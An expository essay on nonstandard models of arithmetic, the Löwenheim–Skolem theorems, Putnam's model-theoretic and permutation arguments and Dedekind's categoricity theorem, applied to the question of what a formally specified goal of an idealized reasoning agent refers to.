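# Nonstandard models and what a formally specified goal refers to

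## How a definition can fit more than one structure

In mathematical logic, a nonstandard model of a set of axioms is a structure that satisfies every axiom but differs in form from the one the axioms were written to describe. The best-known examples are number systems that obey the usual rules of addition and multiplication but contain extra "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Logicians have known since the 1920s that unintended models are common, and they cause no problems in most mathematical work.

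Nonstandard models are more awkward when the axioms describe what somebody wants. Researchers who study idealized reasoning agents often write an agent's goal as a logical definition, and the agent then works from the definition alone. If several structures fit the definition, it is unclear which one the goal is about, or whether anything settles the question. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s and 1980s that no description can single out what its own words refer to. Others have replied that something can settle what the words refer to, and have proposed a stronger logic, the physical running of computers, natural divisions in the world, or causal contact with the things in question. The dispute starts from a few theorems of logic, most of them from the first half of the twentieth century.

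### Formal goals and two examples

A formal goal consists of a formal language, axioms in that language, and either a formula to make true or a quantity to maximize. In Nesov's *Notion of preference in ambient control*, for example, the agent reasons in a theory such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual first-order axioms for the natural numbers, or ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. Nesov adds two symbols to the language, A for the agent's action and U for the resulting utility, each with its own defining axioms, and calls the axioms for U the agent's preference. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A = X, then U = Y" and performs the X with the highest Y it has found. It handles these formulas as strings of text and has no separate access to what they mean.

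Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, use a similar design. Their agent has a definition, in the language of set theory, of a function that gives the expected utility of each action after each observation. They do not assume anyone ever computes a value of this function. The agent departs from its default action only if it has a proof that the alternative's expected utility is at least as high.

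A first example, from the same paper, is an agent that wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. If the ticks of a clock are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and P(t) means that the button is pressed at tick t, then the goal formula is ∃t P(t), or "the button is pressed at some time".

The second example is "machine M never halts". A Turing machine is an idealized computer that follows a fixed program step by step and either halts or runs forever. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (Michel 2009) describes M, which lists the theorems of PA one after another and halts if it reaches a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The goal formula is "for every t, M is still running at step t". No agent can affect whether this goal is met. (Nesov's framework allows for such cases, in which the definition leaves only one possible outcome whatever the agent does.) The example is still useful because the goal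 of keeping some process running forever has the same logical form, and logicians know exactly what can be proved about M in PA.

### Structures, truth and form

In logic, a language starts from a list of symbols. The language of arithmetic has four of its own: 0, 1, + and ·. A structure specifies what they stand for. It consists of a domain, which can be any non-empty collection of objects, and an assignment that pairs 0 and 1 with objects in the domain and + and · with operations on it.

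Truth in a structure is then defined from small formulas up to large ones. An equation is true when both sides name the same object. "φ and ψ" is true when φ is true and ψ is true. "There is an x such that φ" is true when some object in the domain satisfies φ, and "for every x, φ" is true when every object in the domain does. This restriction to the domain causes most of the trouble, since changing the domain can change whether a sentence is true without changing the sentence.

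Axioms cut down the range of structures. Van Oosten's *Introduction to Peano Arithmetic* (1999) gives PA as follows, with each line holding for all x and y:

1. x + 1 is not 0.
2. If x + 1 = y + 1, then x = y.
3. x + 0 = x.
4. x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1.
5. x · 0 = 0.
6. x · (y + 1) = (x · y) + x.
7. Induction: if φ is true of 0, and φ is true of y + 1 whenever it is true of y, then φ is true of everything.

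Line 7 stands for infinitely many axioms, one for each formula φ of the language. The language doesn't need a separate symbol for the order of the numbers, because x < y can abbreviate "there is a z such that x + (z + 1) = y".

A clock face with three hours, 0, 1 and 2, where 2 + 1 = 0, satisfies lines 2 to 7 but not line 1, so it is not a model of PA. The ordinary natural numbers satisfy all seven lines. They are the intended structure, which logicians call the standard model.

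Two structures for the same language are isomorphic when some one-to-one matching of their objects takes 0 to 0, 1 to 1, sums to sums and products to products. Isomorphic structures make exactly the same sentences true, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nonstandard Models of True Arithmetic* points out, so no axiom can rule out one without ruling out the other. It is easy to make an isomorphic copy of a structure from any other collection with the same number of objects. We match the two collections one-to-one in any way and carry the interpretation of every symbol across the matching. Button and Walsh (2015) call this the Push-Through Construction in *Structure and Categoricity*.

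Set theorists do this when they build numbers out of sets. In John von Neumann's version, each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 2 = {0, 1}. In Ernst Zermelo's version, each number contains only its predecessor, so 2 = {1}. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf observed in 1965 that the choice makes no difference to arithmetic.

So no set of axioms has exactly one model. At most, the axioms can be categorical, meaning that all their models are isomorphic. Some axioms aren't meant to be categorical. Button and Walsh cite group theory, which is useful precisely because it applies to many different structures. A goal might also be written to fit many structures, but whoever wrote the button goal presumably had one particular sequence of ticks in mind.

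### Numbers beyond the numbers

PA is not categorical. The proof uses the completeness theorem for first-order logic, the logic of "for every object" and "there is an object", which Kurt Gödel proved in 1929. According to the theorem, a sentence has a proof from given axioms exactly when it is true in every model of those axioms. An equivalent version, which is often easier to use, is that a set of axioms has a model if no contradiction follows from it.

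Compactness follows from completeness because proofs are finite. Each proof uses only finitely many axioms, so if a contradiction follows from an infinite set of axioms, it follows from some finite part of the set. If every finite part has a model, then no finite part yields a contradiction, and so neither does the whole set. By completeness, the whole set therefore has a model.

Now add a new constant symbol c to the language of arithmetic, and add to PA the infinitely many axioms

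c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, c > 3, …

Any finite part of this enlarged list contains only finitely many of the new axioms. If the largest number in them is, say, 5,000, the ordinary natural numbers satisfy that part when c stands for 5,001. Every finite part therefore has a model, and by compactness so does the whole list. In that model c stands for an object greater than every ordinary number, so the model is nonstandard.

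Richer axioms do not rule out nonstandard models. The MIT notes apply the argument to "true arithmetic", the set of all sentences true in the standard model. This set goes far beyond anything people could write down or recognize as true, yet it still has a nonstandard model. Embedding arithmetic in a larger theory of sets and real numbers does not rule out nonstandard models either, because compactness applies to the larger theory too.

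The same argument works for the button. Let the language include P, and let induction cover formulas that contain P. Add the goal formula ∃t P(t), along with "no press at tick 0", "no press at tick 1", "no press at tick 2" and so on. Any finite part of this list is true in an ordinary world where the press comes late enough. So the whole list has a model, and in that model the goal formula is true although no press occurs at any of the ticks 0, 1, 2, …. If the axioms describing the situation allow a first press later than any given tick, they also allow one later than all of these ticks. A deadline would block the argument. PA proves that any number below 1,000 is one of 0, 1, 2, …, 999, so only a press at one of those ticks can make "the button is pressed before tick 1,000" true.

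#### What the extra numbers look like

Let a be a nonstandard number. It has a successor a + 1, and since it is not 0 it also has a predecessor a − 1, which is again nonstandard. Repeating this in both directions gives a chain with no beginning and no end:

…, a − 2, a − 1, a, a + 1, a + 2, …

The chain is ordered like the integers and lies wholly above the standard numbers. There must also be a higher chain, because a + a exists and is larger than a + n for every standard n. There are lower chains as well. Every number is even or odd, so either a or a − 1 has an exact half, which is nonstandard and lies in a chain below a's. By the same reasoning, there is a number from a third chain halfway between any two numbers from different chains.

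There is therefore no lowest or highest chain, and between any two chains there is another. Any countable order of this kind (one whose members can be listed as first, second, third and so on) has the same form as the rational numbers. nLab's *nonstandard model of arithmetic* uses this fact to determine the order of every countable nonstandard model. The standard numbers come first, followed by a copy of the rationals with each rational replaced by a chain of integers.

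These models must share the same order, but they can differ in their arithmetic. For any set of ordinary primes, a compactness argument gives a countable model containing a number that is divisible by every prime in the set and by no other ordinary prime. Each countable model contains only countably many numbers, so it can cover only countably many of these sets. Since there are as many sets of primes as real numbers, covering them all takes that many models. PA therefore has as many countable models as there are real numbers, no two of them isomorphic.

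Adding an axiom that every number is standard is not possible, because no formula of the language expresses it. As van Oosten shows, PA proves that if a formula is true of some number, there is a least number it is true of. If a formula were true of exactly the nonstandard numbers, one of them would have to be the least, but each of them has a nonstandard predecessor. For the same reason, the late button press has a definite first tick inside its model, and at the tick before it the button is untouched. Counting up from 0 never reaches either tick. Second-order logic, in which formulas can also refer to every collection of numbers, does have an induction axiom that excludes the extra chains, but there is a dispute about what "every collection" refers to.

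### Models of every infinite size

Compactness gives models with too many numbers in them. A pair of theorems named after Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem shows that first-order axioms have hardly any control over the size of their infinite models. In the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem's Paradox*, for a countable collection of first-order sentences:

- Upward: if the sentences have any infinite model, they have a model of the same size as any infinite set one cares to name.
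- Downward: if they have a model of some infinite size, then for every smaller infinite size that model contains a smaller model of that size, in which exactly the same sentences are true.

The proof of the upward theorem reuses the trick with c. Add a constant for each member of some huge set, with axioms saying that the constants all name different objects. Every finite part of the resulting theory is easy to satisfy in the original infinite model, so the whole theory has a model at least as large as the set. The downward theorem then reduces that model to the desired size. Isomorphic structures have equally many objects, so Button and Walsh conclude that no countable first-order theory with an infinite model is categorical. This applies to set theory, and so to the utility function that Fallenstein and Soares define in its language.

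In 1922, Skolem raised a puzzle about applying the downward theorem to set theory. Georg Cantor had proved that some sets, such as the set of real numbers, are uncountable, meaning that they are too large to be matched one-to-one with the natural numbers. Cantor's theorem follows from the axioms of ZFC, so it is true in every model of ZFC. But if ZFC has a model, it has a countable one. The puzzle is how a sentence saying that uncountable sets exist can be true in a model whose domain is countable.

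Most mathematicians today accept essentially the answer Skolem gave. "x is uncountable" abbreviates a formula of the form "there is no f such that f matches the natural numbers with x". Inside the countable model, "there is no f" covers only the objects in that model's domain. A matching exists outside that domain, so the formula can be true in the model of a set that is countable when seen from outside, without contradiction. The puzzle shows that a mathematical word can change what it applies to while its definition stays the same. This can happen to any word in a formal goal if the word's definition contains "every" or "some".

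The Stanford entry also notes that first-order sentences can express finite quantities, such as "has two members" or "has seventeen members". If a goal concerns a situation with a fixed finite number of objects, axioms can completely determine that situation's structure, but they generally can't do this for goals about "some time" or "forever".

### Halting at a nonstandard time

PA has no symbols for machines, so a statement about a machine has to be coded as a statement about numbers, and its truth in a model can therefore depend on nonstandard numbers. A single number can describe a machine's condition at one step (its internal state and the contents of its tape), and a list of such numbers describes a run. Gödel found a way to pack a list of any length into two numbers, a and m, using only addition and multiplication. The entries are the remainders when a is divided by m + 1, 2m + 1,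 3m + 1 and so on. For instance, a = 7 and m = 2 encode the list 1, 2, since 7 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3 and remainder 2 on division by 5. "The machine M halts" can then be written in arithmetic as "there is a number that codes a run of M in which each entry follows correctly from the one before and the last entry is a halted state."

Suppose a machine actually halts, say at step 97. Every model of PA contains 97, because it contains 0 and 1 and is closed under addition. It also contains the number that codes the 97-step run. Checking that code involves only sums, products and comparisons of particular standard numbers, all of which PA settles correctly, so the machine halts in every model. More generally, PA proves every true sentence of the form "there is an n such that …" if what follows can be checked by a bounded search (Van Oosten sets this as an exercise).

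That exercise comes with a warning that the same does not hold for the negations of such sentences, and M is a counterexample. M never halts, because all the axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers and so no contradiction follows from them. But if PA proved that M never halts, it would also prove that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent theory of this kind. So PA does not prove "M never halts". By the completeness theorem, a sentence that PA does not prove is false in at least one model of PA, so there is a model of PA in which M halts.

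In the unintended model, M halts at a nonstandard step. It can't halt at step 0, 1, 2, or any other standard step, because for each of these PA proves that M is still running. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* shows exactly where an attempted proof by induction fails. The proof needs the claim that if M is running at step t, it is still running at step t + 1. In the unintended model this is true for every standard t but false for one nonstandard t. The "contradiction" that M finds at that point has a nonstandard code number. It passes every arithmetical test for being a proof of 0 = 1, but it is not a proof that anybody could write out.

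A theory stronger than PA has the same problem with a different machine. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) discusses the counterpart of M that searches for contradictions in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot settle that machine's behavior. These machines need not be large. The bbchallenge wiki's *Logical independence* records a machine from February 2026 with 372 internal states whose behavior PA cannot settle. By 21 October 2026 the wiki had a 215-state machine whose behavior ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) cannot settle, and any machine that ZF cannot settle is also one that PA cannot settle.

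Nonstandard numbers alone do not make M halt. In the models that the MIT notes construct, every sentence true of the ordinary numbers stays true, including "M never halts", and M keeps running through all the extra chains. Models can disagree about a sentence only when the axioms leave it unsettled. The button example is more exposed to this problem than the example of M, because whether a press occurs is a fact about the situation, which arithmetic alone could not settle even if every arithmetical truth were an axiom. The two cases merge if a computer program presses the button when, and only when, M halts. The button is then never pressed in the intended structure, but the goal "the button is pressed at some time" is achieved in some models of PA.

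The problem can be worse for a goal that maximizes a quantity, because the quantity may take any value, depending on the model. In *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory*, Hamkins (2022) stresses that a program can meaningfully run inside a nonstandard model, even for a nonstandard number of steps, since arithmetic can express each part of the computation. Hamkins then reviews a theorem of W. Hugh Woodin about the universal algorithm, a program that prints a list of numbers. PA proves that the list is finite, and in the standard model the program prints nothing. Yet for every finite list of ordinary numbers, there is a model of PA in which the program prints exactly that list. One can then lengthen the list at will by moving to a larger model that adds new numbers only above the old ones.

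The program searches for a proof, from a limited portion of the axioms, that it will not print a certain batch of numbers next and then stop. When it finds such a proof, it prints that batch. Each proof must use a smaller portion of the axioms than the last, so the program eventually stops printing. Hamkins (2018), in *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm*, shows that the number measuring each portion is always nonstandard, which is why the program prints nothing in the standard model. If an agent were told to maximize "the last number this program prints, or 0 if it prints none", that quantity would be 0 in the intended structure and 10, or a billion, in others that satisfy the same axioms.

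### Three gaps between a definition and its target

A formal goal can fail to specify what its author meant because a structure with a different form also satisfies it. The nonstandard ticks, the late halting of M and the countable universe of sets are examples. More axioms can rule out some of these models, and a stronger logic may rule out all of them.

A definition can also be true of a structure that has the right form but is made of the wrong objects. No axiom in any logic of the usual kind can rule this out, because isomorphic structures agree on every sentence. Button and Walsh illustrate this with the numeral "27". The Push-Through Construction yields a structure for arithmetic in which "27" stands for any object one likes. Few people mind this about numbers, but Putnam's permutation argument extends the construction to ordinary words such as "button", where it matters a good deal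 which object the word stands for.

The remaining gap arises when the agent's world-model, the internal representation it uses to predict its surroundings, no longer contains the terms in which the goal was written. Suppose the author wrote the button goal for an agent that represents the world as a list of household objects, and the agent later predicts everything using a physics of fields that has no symbol for "button" or "press". Nonstandard and isomorphic models are rival interpretations of the same language, but here the agent no longer uses that language. Someone, or something in the agent's design, has to specify what counts as a press in the new world-model.

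## The view that no description settles what a goal refers to

Putnam argued that no description of the world settles what words like "cow" and "cat" refer to, just as none settles what the numeral "27" refers to. However much people write about cats, all of it is also true on some reading in which "cat" refers to other things. If he is right, a formal goal that mentions diamonds does not single out diamonds, however long its definition is.

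Putnam aimed the argument at a picture of language he called metaphysical realism, and did not conclude that people can't talk about cats. On this picture, the world is independent of anyone's thoughts, each word corresponds to some piece of it, and even the best theory people could ever have might be false. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, contrast Putnam with W. V. Quine, who accepted that reference is indeterminate. Putnam found the indeterminacy unacceptable and blamed metaphysical realism for it.

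### From a consistent theory to a true one

Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, starts with an ideal theory, T. It is complete and consistent, it predicts every observation correctly, and it is as simple and elegant as anyone could wish. Putnam leaves open only whether T is true. He assumes that the world has infinitely many pieces and that T correctly implies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* adds an assumption that Putnam leaves unstated here, that T has a formulation in first-order logic. The argument then has four steps:

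1. T is consistent, so by the completeness theorem it has a model. The objects in this model could be anything, for example real numbers.
2. T has only infinite models, so by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems it has a model of every infinite size. Choose a model M with exactly as many objects as the world has pieces.
3. Match the objects of M one-to-one with the pieces of the world.
4. Carry the interpretation of every word across the matching. If "cow" applies to certain objects in M, let it now apply to the pieces of the world matched with them.

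This gives an interpretation of T in the real world on which every sentence of T is true. T can therefore be false only if this is the wrong interpretation, and a realist has to explain what makes it wrong. Putnam argues that the interpretation fits observation as well as theory. If there seems to be a cow in front of someone at noon, T contains the sentence that there is one, and the interpretation makes that sentence true.

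The point about observation leaves a gap, because the pieces that now count as "cows" may be nowhere near the person looking. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, closes it by letting observation fix as much as it possibly could. He takes the set of all things and events that people can observe, and a list of observation words such as "red", "hard" and "touches". He supposes that each word applies to the right members of the set, and that T has a name for every member and implies all the correct observation sentences about them. Any model of T must then contain a stand-in for each observable thing. Replacing the stand-ins with the things themselves, and adjusting the predicates to match, gives a model in which "red" applies, among observable things, to exactly the red ones. But nothing has fixed what the words not on the list refer to, or even what "touches" means when applied to molecules.

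This concession would do little to settle what a goal about diamonds refers to. An observer can feel that a stone is hard, but "carbon atom" is not an observation word, and neither is "diamond" if it means a certain arrangement of carbon atoms.

Lewis (1984) points out in *Putnam's Paradox* that the proof never uses the assumption that T is ideal. It works for any consistent theory, even a careless one, as long as the world has enough things in it. Lewis traces the core of the argument to M. H. A. Newman, who used it against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Suppose the axioms of a formal goal contain a mistake about diamonds. If the words of the goal refer to whatever makes the axioms true, then, oddly, the axioms are correct statements about something other than diamonds.

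### Shuffling the objects

Putnam's other argument starts from a correct interpretation and reassigns which objects its words refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* illustrates the method with three sprinters and the predicate "is Jamaican". A slightly larger example shows how the method affects what a goal refers to.

Suppose the world contains four things: a large diamond, a small diamond, a pebble and a coin. Only the large diamond and the coin are in a safe. The language has four names, a, b, c and d, and two predicates, D for "is a diamond" and S for "is in the safe". Now suppose we change what every name and predicate refers to by swapping the large diamond with the pebble and the small diamond with the coin.

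| Symbol | Intended structure | Permuted structure |
|---|---|---|
| a | the large diamond | the pebble |
| b | the small diamond | the coin |
| c | the pebble | the large diamond |
| d | the coin | the small diamond |
| D | the two diamonds | the pebble and the coin |
| S | the large diamond and the coin | the pebble and the small diamond |

"a is a diamond" is true in both the intended structure and the permuted one, where a stands for the pebble and D applies to it. "b is in the safe" is false in both. In the permuted structure, b stands for the coin, and S applies only to the pebble and the small diamond. The six other sentences that combine one name with one predicate also keep their truth values. So does "exactly one diamond is in the safe", although the pebble is now the one object that makes it true.

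Longer sentences also keep their truth values after the swap, because the two structures are isomorphic. This is the Push-Through Construction again, except that the new structure uses the same objects as the old one.

If the goal is "maximize the number of diamonds", the formal quantity is the number of things x such that D(x), which is 2 in both structures. It had to be the same in both because, as Sher explains in *The model-theoretic argument*, permuting objects leaves some notions unchanged, among them identity, "every", "some" and the size of a collection. So the quantity has the right value, but in the permuted structure it is the number of pebbles and coins.

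An author might try to repair the definition by adding that diamonds are harder than everything else, which requires a new symbol, H, for "is harder than". H relates the large diamond to the pebble in the intended structure, and the pebble to the large diamond in the permuted one. The sentences "a is harder than c" and "every diamond is harder than everything that is not a diamond" both stay true, because H no longer stands for being harder. The author could then define diamond as a crystal of carbon, carbon by its six protons, and protons by their mass and charge. The word "six" would keep its meaning, but "proton", "mass" and "charge" would all change what they refer to. Each clause that adds something to the definition needs new words, and the permutation applies to those words as well.

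A goal also concerns outcomes that never happen, since the agent has to compare what would follow from different actions. Putnam proved in his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History* that words can always be reinterpreted without changing which sentences are true in any possible world. The pebble and coin match the two diamonds in number now but would not if somebody cut a third diamond, so such a reinterpretation has to vary between worlds. Abbott and Hauser summarize Putnam's example, in which "cat\*" applies to cherries in any world where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree. It applies to cats in worlds where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, and to quarks in all other worlds. "Mat\*" switches between trees and mats in the same way. "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is then true in exactly the worlds where a cat is on a mat.

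For the diamond goal, this means choosing a separate permutation for each possible outcome. In every outcome, D then applies to exactly as many things as there are diamonds, so the permutations change what the goal is about without changing which outcomes score higher.

### What the two routes assume

The first route requires T to be first-order, because the completeness and Löwenheim–Skolem theorems do not hold for second-order logic with its usual interpretation. As stated, it also requires the world to be infinite. In a footnote, Putnam extends it to finite worlds. If the world has N things and T allows there to be exactly N things, one can pick a model with N objects and continue as before. But a theory that implies there are infinitely many things would still be false in a finite world. Lewis thinks the argument allows only this kind of error about the world, and he finds it incredible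 that an ideal theory could be wrong about nothing except how many things there are.

The permutation route needs none of these assumptions, and four objects were enough for it. As Sher stresses, it works in any logic with the standard kind of model theory, so a stronger logic that excluded every nonstandard number would not stop D from standing for the pebble and the coin. But it proves less than the first route, because it needs an interpretation that already makes the theory true, whereas the first route builds one from consistency alone. It shows that a true theory is true on many interpretations, which is enough to raise doubt about what a goal refers to, but it does not show that an ideal theory has to be true.

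Both routes assume that only facts about whole sentences, such as which ones are true, constrain what words refer to. *The Price of Inscrutability* calls this view "sentential constraints". If anything links individual words to individual things, the permuted interpretation can be wrong even though it gets every sentence right. Most of Putnam's opponents therefore look for such a link.

The assumption seems to fit some machines better than people. In the 1980 paper Putnam considers the idea, then popular in cognitive psychology, that the brain is a computer with an internal language, "mentalese". The program for using this language deals only with what is inside the computer. Putnam asks how its words could then come to stand for sets of things outside the computer. The same question arises for Nesov's agent, which has only its strings of text.

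### The "just more theory" reply

A natural objection is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, cause people to say "cat". Putnam answers that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory". If the causal theory is added to T, the enlarged theory also has permuted interpretations, in which "causes" stands for some other relation, one that links the permuted "cats" to uses of "cat". The causal theory is true on those interpretations. It could rule them out only if what Putnam calls "metaphysical glue" already attached "causes" to one particular relation, but the original question was how any word gets attached to anything.

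He treats other proposals in the same way. Pointing at a cat does not help, because a gesture needs interpreting as much as a word does. Appealing to what people would observe if they looked more closely does not help either, because statements about what would happen can be added to the theory, and some interpretation of "would" will then make the right ones true.

Putnam's reply applies to any proposed constraint, which makes it powerful but also makes some philosophers suspicious of it. Lewis answered that an interpretation must obey the constraint itself, not merely make a statement of the constraint true, though Shamik Dasgupta has defended Putnam against Lewis's own version of this answer. Sher objects to the way Putnam thinks of theories. Alfred Tarski designed models to identify which sentences follow logically from which, so he deliberately let the reference of words like "cat" and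 "cause" vary. Sher therefore finds it unsurprising that models fail to determine what such words refer to. Real theories, on Sher's view, come with some of their words already interpreted. Researchers can hold "cause" fixed while they study reference, and later hold other words fixed while they revise their account of causes.

This seems right as a description of human science, but it helps less with a formal goal, because the axioms an agent receives may be uninterpreted strings. Something besides the axioms, such as a sensor or a history of use, would have to fix what some of the words refer to, and a defender of the goal would have to say what that is.

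### Internal realism

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Putnam, Hilary (1926–2016)* (2017) dates an apparent major shift in Putnam's thought to 1976, when he gave up metaphysical realism for what he called internal realism. By 1980 he had concluded that people who are vulnerable to the argument go wrong by imagining a language whose use is completely settled but which still lacks an interpretation, and then looking for something to supply one. Putnam thinks nothing could: "We interpret our languages or nothing does."

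Putnam's alternative borrows from the philosopher Michael Dummett. On this view, understanding a sentence means knowing what would verify it, rather than knowing which arrangement of pieces of the world would make it true. Someone who can use "cat" in this way already understands the word. It then follows trivially from the definition of "refers" that "cat" refers to cats. Some interpretations still exchange cats and dogs, but they are unintended simply because no one intends "cat" to refer to dogs. Putnam says a metaphysical realist cannot give this answer, because the word "cat" in the answer would also need an interpretation.

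A critic might ask how Putnam knows that his theory has only one intended interpretation. In the 1977 paper, Putnam replies that the question has no absolute sense. For example, a world that consists of a straight line can be described as made up of points. Another description recognizes only segments, and treats talk of points as talk about sets of ever shorter segments. "Point" has a unique intended interpretation for someone who uses the first description, but someone who uses the second can interpret the first speaker's word in many acceptable ways, since many different sets of segments would do. Putnam denies that any fact independent of both descriptions settles what "point" refers to.

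On this position, an ideal theory cannot be false, and some facts become what Putnam calls "soft", meaning they depend partly on people's interests and decisions. Lewis doubts that the argument forces anyone to accept these unwelcome consequences. Even if every step succeeded, there would still be a world with parts that nobody invented, and sentences would still be true or false on each interpretation. The only problem would be that there were too many interpretations. By 1994, Putnam had moved on to a different view, "natural realism".

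Internal realism, applied to a formal goal, would make the meaning of D depend on how somebody checks whether a thing is D. A jeweller can check whether a stone is a diamond. An agent that only searches for proofs would understand D only as far as its proofs went, and adding axioms would change what it could prove without giving it any way to examine a stone.

### Van Fraassen's response

In *Putnam's Paradox*, the philosopher of science van Fraassen (1997) accepts the logic of the argument but denies that it threatens the language in which people state it. Putnam tells the reader to "pick" a model and map it onto the world. The theorems show that suitable mappings exist, but not that anyone can specify one. Similarly, there are many ways to assign coordinates to the surface of a perfect sphere in geometry, but nobody can choose a north pole, because no point differs from any other. People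 can choose one on the Earth because they can identify places independently of the coordinates.

This leads to a dilemma. If we cannot describe the things in the world, we cannot specify any interpretation that assigns them to words. If we can describe them, we can also tell right interpretations from wrong ones. For example, anybody who can use the word "cat" can say that an interpretation of English is wrong unless it assigns cats to "cat".

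Van Fraassen locates the error in the step from "true on some interpretation" to "true". His example is a language with a single predicate, "water", and a theory which implies that infinitely many things are water and infinitely many are not. Suppose that every sample of water consists of molecules and that there are only finitely many such molecules. The theory is then false on every interpretation on which "water" refers to water. Putnam's construction yields another interpretation on which the theory is true, but an English speaker who asks whether the theory is true is not asking about that interpretation.

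Van Fraassen calls the sentence "'cat' denotes cats" a pragmatic tautology, though he may seem to have simply assumed it. It isn't a necessary truth, because English might have developed so that "cat" denoted rats. But no one who counts "cat" as a word of their own language can coherently deny it. So it makes no sense for speakers to worry that their own word "cat" might fail to refer to some cats. Piet, who speaks Dutch, is asking a real question when he asks in Dutch whether the foreign word "cat" is a word for cats, and he has to investigate how English speakers use it to find the answer.

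This response does not explain how words come to refer. Van Fraassen leaves that to the empirical study of language and denies that there is a separate philosophical problem, which will not satisfy philosophers who think there is one. But the response does show a difference between the person who writes a formal goal and the agent. The writer can say in English that D stands for diamonds, and can reject the reading on which it stands for a pebble and a coin. Van Fraassen grants, however, that Putnam's argument applies to anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language, and an agent that receives only axioms has no more to go on than they do. If D refers to anything in the agent's own workings, finding out what it refers to would take an investigation like Piet's. He can watch what English speakers do when a cat walks in, and a list of their sentences would not include that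 evidence.

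## The view that a stronger logic settles reference

Putnam's permutation argument works in every logic, so no logic can attach the word "diamond" to diamonds. But many goals depend mainly on the form of a structure. The goal "the button is pressed at some time", for example, depends on whether the ticks of the clock are just 0, 1, 2 and so on, or include others that come after all of these. First-order axioms cannot exclude the extra ticks, but second-order axioms can on their usual reading, as Richard Dedekind in effect proved in 1888. The dispute is about what gives the second-order axioms that reading, especially when a machine is reading them.

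### Induction over every collection

Second-order logic has variables for collections of objects, relations and functions, as well as for single objects. Ordinary speech sometimes seems to need it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2007) gives George Boolos's example "There are some critics who admire only each other". The sentence implies that a certain group of critics exists, but not how large it is.

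Second-order arithmetic replaces PA's infinitely many induction axioms with a single sentence:

∀X [(X(0) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → X(y + 1))) → ∀y X(y)]

In words, if a collection contains 0, and contains y + 1 whenever it contains y, then it contains everything.

In a nonstandard model of PA, the collection of standard numbers contains 0, and adding 1 never leads out of it, but it leaves out the nonstandard numbers. First-order induction does not apply to this collection, because no formula of arithmetic defines it. The second-order induction axiom covers every collection, definable or not, so the nonstandard model violates the axiom.

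*Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* illustrates the difference between first-order and second-order induction with someone who answers yes or no to each number. They say yes to 0, and never say yes to one number and no to the next. First-order induction implies that they will never say no if their answers follow a rule that arithmetic can express. Second-order induction implies this even if they answer at random.

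Dedekind raised this problem in a letter, quoted in Maddy and Väänänen's *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (2022), where he asks how to cleanse the number sequence of "alien intruders". He defined the numbers as the things that belong to every collection that contains the first number and is closed under "next". This definition refers to every collection so that it can avoid mentioning counting. Dedekind rejected the more obvious definition, that the numbers are whatever one can reach from the first number in finitely many steps, as circular because "finitely many" already presupposes the numbers.

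### Dedekind's theorem

Suppose two number systems, N and N′, both satisfy three axioms: zero is not a successor, different numbers have different successors, and second-order induction holds. Let 0 and S be zero and the successor function in N, and let 0′ and S′ be their counterparts in N′. The proof that N and N′ are isomorphic builds a matching between them.

1. For each b in N, look for a way to give every number from 0 to b a partner in N′, so that 0 gets 0′, and whenever x gets x′, Sx gets S′x′.
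2. For b = 0 there is exactly one way. If there is exactly one way for b, there is exactly one for Sb: keep the partners already given, and give Sb the successor of b's partner. By induction in N, there is exactly one way for every b.
3. These partial matchings never conflict, so together they give every member of N exactly one partner in N′.
4. Everything in N′ is a partner. 0′ is one, and if x′ is the partner of x, then S′x′ is the partner of Sx. By induction in N′, the collection of partners contains all of N′.
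5. No two members of N share a partner. If any did, there would be a first number x that shared its partner with some later y. It could not be 0, because the partner of y is a successor and 0′ is not. So x and y are both successors, and the numbers just before them have partners with the same successor. Those partners are therefore the same, which means that x was not the first.

The matching takes zero to zero and successors to successors. It also preserves sums and products, because the usual rules for + and · determine them step by step from the successor operation.

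The proof would fail at step 4 in first-order PA. "Is the partner of something in N" describes members of N′ by their relation to a different system, and the language of N′ may have no formula for it. If N′ is nonstandard and N is standard, the members of N′ that have partners in N are exactly the standard ones.

The theorem rules out the late button press. The infinite list of sentences that allowed it now has no model, although every finite part of the list does, so compactness fails in second-order logic. The machine M, which searches for contradictions in PA, runs forever in every model of the second-order axioms. More generally, a categorical set of axioms settles every sentence in its language, because the same sentences are true in isomorphic structures. According to *Tracing Internal Categoricity* (2020), the early axiomatizations of mathematical theories were categorical, unlike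 the modern first-order ones.

### Logical pinpointing

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses Dedekind's theorem to explain how we can refer to numbers. Numbers have no location and cause nothing, so nobody can find the number 2 by following a chain of causes. In his dialogue *Logical Pinpointing*, one speaker has to explain numbers to a logician who came into existence five minutes ago and has never heard of them.

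The speaker says that 0 is a number and that every number has a successor. The logician pictures two numbers that are each other's successors. The speaker rules this out by adding that 0 is not a successor, so the logician moves the loop further along, making 1 the successor of 2. The speaker rules that out too by adding that different numbers have different successors. The logician can still picture a second chain beside the one that starts at 0, and points out that no first-order axiom will rule it out. Second-order induction rules it out, and the logician then declares the job finished, because any meaningful question about numbers now has an answer, even if nobody knows it.

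Yudkowsky concludes that the axioms "pin down that we're talking about numbers as opposed to something else" and are not assumptions about things people had already identified. On this view, words for physical things refer through causal links, while words for mathematical things refer through axioms.

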